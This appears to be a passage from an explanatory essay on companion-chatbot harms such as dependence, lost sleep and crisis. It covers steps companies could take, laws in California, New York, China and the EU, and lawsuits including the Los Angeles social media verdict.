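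The company should send the notice to every subscriber, so that nobody receives it because software has classified them as lonely. It could add an optional question about sleep. If the notice cut monthly retention from 90% to 89%, the company would lose about $9 in expected revenue per subscriber, so some companies will resist even this.

Now suppose Dana answers that they lose sleep most nights because of the chatbot and have twice tried to cut down. Dana's own report is moderate evidence of harm. The company should stop marketing to Dana, turn off prompts to return, and offer a nightly limit that Dana sets and that takes effect the next day. It should also ask Dana to confirm the renewal before charging them again, because someone struggling to stop may stay subscribed only because the charge is automatic. When Dana reaches the limit, the chatbot should simply say goodnight. If Dana declines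 all of this and renews, the company should accept the decision and ask again in a few months.

The evidence is strong if Dana writes about a plan to die, or hasn't slept for four days and believes that the chatbot has revealed a secret mission. The renewal no longer matters, and a failed payment shouldn't end the conversation. The chatbot should encourage Dana to contact a crisis line or someone nearby, trained staff should review the case quickly, and the company should alert Dana's trusted contact if there is one. If the chatbot has been endorsing the mission, the company should correct its replies at once and stop its memory from carrying the delusion into new chats. The company can keep the chatbot from making the crisis worse without knowing whether the chatbot started it.

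A company can have strong evidence that Dana is in danger without having strong evidence that using the chatbot is the cause. It would have evidence of the cause if, for example, Dana slept well during two separate weeks away from the chatbot and badly after each return. The company could then suggest that Dana cut back gradually, help Dana export old conversations and refund the unused part of the subscription.

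The table compares the steps under two explanations for Dana's heavy use.

| Step | If use causes the harm | If vulnerable people simply use it more |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and capped metrics | Block updates that would make it worse | Cost some growth |
| No marketing to flagged users | Removes pressure to stay | Costs some sales |
| No manipulative goodbyes | Makes it easier to leave | Makes it easier to leave |
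| A limit the user sets | Frees time for sleep and friends | Does little harm, because the user can remove it |
| Crisis referral | May save a life | May save a life |
| A forced limit | Helps, perhaps after a hard adjustment | Takes away a comfort |
| Removing the companion | Ends the harm but may cause grief | Causes grief with no benefit |

Only forced limits and removal depend on which explanation is right, so a company can justify the other steps now and use one of them to investigate the cause. It could invite a random half of its heaviest users to set a nightly limit, not invite the other half, and ask both halves about sleep and loneliness three months later. Suppose 40% of those invited set a limit, and poor sleep is two percentage points less common in the invited half than in the other. If the invitation had no other effect, the limit reduced poor sleep by five percentage points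 among those who set one (2/0.4). If the invited half were lonelier, the limits would have taken away something that helped.

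## What the law requires and who can be held liable

Most of what a company could do for Dana is still voluntary. American states have passed laws on companion chatbots since 2025, but these mainly concern suicide and minors. China also regulates emotional dependence in adults. People who say a chatbot harmed them can also sue, and the company's own measurements may be used as evidence against it.

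### Detecting risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service. The law took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

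Under SB 243, the duty to refer begins with something the user writes. The law doesn't require a company to look for signs of a crisis in usage patterns, or to look for dependence at all. New York's companion law, S3008C, in force since November 2025, also focuses on users in crisis. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), it concerns detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer.

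China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude work assistants and study tools. The law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), ties two duties to what a provider "discovers" about a user. If the provider discovers that a user tends towards excessive dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. If it discovers clear signs of suicide or self-harm, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

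China's rules are less clear about whether providers must look for dependence. The December 2025 draft, discussed in Carnegie Endowment (2026), would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, but the final text doesn't explicitly require this. It does require them to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to identify safety risks promptly, and a regulator could read these requirements together as a duty to look for dependence. But the rules set no threshold for dependence, so a provider that wanted to find few cases could set its own threshold high, as Sky Betting did.

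### Interrupting long use

California will replace its reminders for minors with limits under a new law named after Adam Raine (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The governor signed it in September.

| Rule | Who it covers | What the company must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules | All users | Remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use | In force |
| New York's S3008C | All users | Remind them that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours | In force |
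| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | Remind them every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | In force, but SB 1119 repeals it |
| California's SB 1119 | Minors | Limit sessions to one hour and daily use to two, unless a parent changes the settings | Begins July 2027 |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a duty to users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation of the rules, the reminder applies to all users.

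Dana, who chats from ten until one, would get one reminder at midnight in China. In New York, the second notice would arrive at one, just as Dana was leaving. In California, an adult would get none. These reminders are all triggered by continuous use, so someone who had many short conversations would not get them. SB 1119's daily limit does include short visits, but only those to one company's chatbots.

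The change in California may also leave six months in which companies have no state duty to remind minors to take a break. SB 1119 sets no separate date for repealing the three-hour reminder, and most California laws take effect on 1 January. If SB 1119 does too, the reminder requirement will end six months before the new limits begin.

### Avoiding exploitation of vulnerability

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company could break the law by unintentionally tuning a chatbot towards what vulnerable people respond to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide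 turnover, whichever is higher.

Loneliness is not on the Act's list, although a serious depressive illness might count as a disability. Significant harm would be even harder to prove. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots had no measurable effect on the average user's health, so a regulator would need evidence about the vulnerable group, which usually only the company could collect.

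In July 2026, AI Accountability Lab knew of no European consumer-protection investigation into companion apps and of only two privacy cases, both brought by Italy's data protection authority. One was the Replika case, and the other was against Character.AI, in which the authority published a preliminary decision that month. The lab also expected the European Commission to propose a Digital Fairness Act, which is likely to cover dark patterns and addictive design. The European Parliament and member states would have to approve the Act before it binds anyone.

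China's ban is broader and covers adults. Providers may not flatter or indulge users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. They must also end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the exit by continuing to talk. Most of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would seem to break that rule.

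The largest Chinese platforms, Doubao (about 345 million monthly users) and Qwen (about 166 million), responded by shutting down their user-built characters around the day the rules took effect, after ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running. The rules require notice before a service ends but set no minimum period, so they did little to prevent the kind of abrupt loss that distressed Replika's users.

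The fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and applies only if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. MiniMax's companion apps earned that much in less than half a day in 2025. The authorities can also suspend a service, which is a much greater threat.

American law has no equivalent for adults. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect in January 2027, ban some manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only when the user is a minor.

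### Reporting

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made and how they detect suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include information that identifies users. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't define them. The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm, because a company whose software catches twice as many suicidal messages will report twice as many referrals and may look twice as dangerous. The state would learn more if companies also had to report how many suicidal messages their software misses in a checked sample.

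China requires providers to submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, change it significantly, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages and how the company handles emergencies. Just Security points out that it doesn't include dependence as a separate category.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show whether the users who bring in the most money are also those the companies' tests identify as at risk. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

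### Protecting minors

SB 1119 comes closest to regulating the product features that raise retention, though only for users under 18. By default, companies must switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility on memory for users of 16 and over. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child return often
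- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively or expressing romantic interest
- asking for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. However, the law's text requires a company to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line when a threat is credible and imminent. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

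SB 243's rules for minors applied only if the company knew the user was a minor, which gave companies a reason not to find out. SB 1119 removes that incentive by requiring companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections for children. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress.

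OpenAI supported the law. AB 1709, signed the same day, was more contentious. It requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media. China forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

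### The Los Angeles verdict

Statutes set minimum duties, but a company that meets them can still be negligent. The most important test so far concerned social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. Half the money was compensation and half was punitive damages, and Meta was responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

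The jury found that both companies were negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It also found that the companies knew the design was dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, for minors and failed to warn adequately of the danger. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim and that two consistently dissented.

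One internal document shown to the jury put Instagram's return rate among 11-year-olds at four times that of competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. According to another, Meta had to bring children in as "tweens" if it wanted to succeed with teenagers. In court, the return rate helped show that Meta knew children were using Instagram and how strongly it held them, though a growth team could read the same figure as good news. Mark Zuckerberg gave the jury the usual defence of retention, asking "why would they keep using the product?" if people were having a bad experience. OpenAI makes much the same argument for return visits.

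According to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026), both companies argued that Kaley had turned to their platforms to cope with existing problems. On this account, her vulnerability led her to use their products more. They pointed to abuse recorded in her medical files, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The companies' account may well be true, but it wasn't a complete defence, because Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and a troubled home can be a substantial factor too. YouTube also cited its own logs, which showed that she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos.

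The verdict is not final. A judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube is also challenging the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). The case was a test for about 2,000 others but doesn't decide them. Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states in August cut short a federal trial, and in October the company settled with a teenager during another trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Settlements pay plaintiffs without resolving the question of causation.

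### How a metric becomes evidence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that a company owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and harmed them as a result. Whether the company's care was reasonable depends on what it knew or should have known. Before trial, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, including surveys, test results and staff messages about them.

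A company that measures a harm therefore has notice of it. In the earlier example, 12% of heavy users surveyed lost sleep with the new version and 10% with the old one. If the company released the update because the difference wasn't statistically significant, a user who later had a breakdown after weeks without sleep could show the jury the survey result. That would make it difficult for the company to say it couldn't have foreseen the risk, though it wouldn't prove that the update caused the breakdown. The 377 messages that OpenAI's system allegedly flagged in Adam Raine's account could likewise be used to show that OpenAI had notice of the risk.

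Knowing about a problem can also increase the damages a company owes. The Los Angeles jury could award punitive damages only because it found malice, oppression or fraud, and those damages doubled the total. But measurement can also help a company if its records show that it looked for a problem, found one and fixed it.

### The suits against chatbot companies

In the best-known case against Character.AI, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, the two companies agreed to settle it along with those of several other families.

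Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, and other plaintiffs, including Allan Brooks, filed seven more suits against it in November 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and points to suicidal thoughts he had years earlier, much as Meta pointed to Kaley's home life. No jury appears to have decided a case of this kind yet.

These plaintiffs may have one advantage over Kaley. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the Los Angeles jurors had to ignore the content she saw and consider only the platforms' design. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. If courts decide that Section 230 doesn't cover them, juries can consider the replies as well as the features that kept the user talking.

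### Why a company might prefer not to look

If knowing about a harm increases a company's liability, not knowing can look cheaper. For example, a hypothetical company might face one lawsuit over a harmful feature.

| What the company does | Chance of losing | Award | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doesn't measure the harm | 20% | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Measures it and does nothing | 40% | $6 million | $2.4 million |
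| Measures it and fixes the feature | 10% | $3 million | $300,000, plus the fix |

If the company can choose not to measure, measuring and fixing saves it money only when the fix costs less than $300,000. If it must measure, its alternative to fixing the problem is to know about it and do nothing, so any fix under $2.1 million saves it money. Requiring measurement therefore leads the company to fix far more, even though the penalties are the same.

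Ignorance protects a company less than the table implies, because courts also ask what it should have known. A jury may also count it against a company that it stopped a study. School districts make this argument about Meta's Project Mercury, which they say the company shut down after finding harm. Complaints also put a company on notice. SB 1119 requires companies to give outsiders a way to report risks to children, and a company that has received 50 such reports would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

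### Measurement, safe harbours and outside researchers

Mandatory measurement addresses the incentive most directly, but it works only if companies can't choose an easy test. SB 1119 makes companies evaluate each kind of harm to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and justify any decision to rely solely on public benchmarks, but they still design the evaluation themselves. Independent audits begin by 2029, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Companion apps together had earned only $221 million worldwide by July 2025, so the exemption probably covers most companies that sell only companion apps. An AI regulator could also copy the British gambling regulator's check on how many customers a company contacts.

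A safe harbour would instead stop courts from holding honest measurement against companies. American evidence law already does something similar for repairs. If a company fixes a hazard after an accident, the plaintiff generally can't use the fix to prove negligence. But extending this protection to measurement could weaken the incentive to fix harm. If a safe harbour removed punitive damages for every company that measured harm, knowing about the harm and doing nothing would cost the company in the example $1.2 million instead of $2.4 million, and it would have no financial reason to make a fix that cost more than $900,000. A better version would protect only companies that act on their findings within a fixed time, and would still let injured users claim compensation.

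Under SB 1119, an audit report becomes confidential once the company gives it to the attorney general. The attorney general can still use it to enforce the law, and the public sees a high-level summary. The text doesn't clearly prevent a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy, so lawyers may still advise companies to have auditors write down as little as possible.

Outside researchers with access to a company's data could study whether its heaviest users are getting worse, a question the company might avoid. To do this, they would need to link usage logs to surveys or medical records, which would require users' consent. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, but the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than most companion apps have.

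### How privacy law limits detection

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process data about someone's health. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection also covers sensitive facts that a company can infer from other data. A score for likely depression is therefore probably health data, even if the user has never mentioned a diagnosis and the score comes only from night-time use. The law makes an exception to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A user who is typing about suicide may still be capable of consenting, so a company can't safely rely on that exception for every user it screens.

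China requires providers to identify users' safety risks while protecting their privacy. Providers also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. On a plain reading, this applies to models for detecting dependence, so the chats that would be most useful for training them are also the most restricted. California's SB 1119 distinguishes more clearly between uses. A company may use a child's data to protect users' safety, but may not use personal information from the conversation to target advertising.

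These limits may restrain careful companies more than careless ones. AI Accountability Lab found that Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use personal data for "any purpose", and that Replika called AI training a contractual necessity, which would leave users no say in it. All five apps it examined acknowledged tracking users for advertising. A company whose lawyers forbid it to screen for depression may therefore compete with others that profile the same people to sell to them.

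A company could ask users at sign-up to consent to crisis detection, separately from any consent to marketing, and tell them who would see an alert. It could then act on what consenting users write without building health profiles of everyone else. Some of the people most at risk would refuse, and the company would have to rely on the chatbot's replies to help them.
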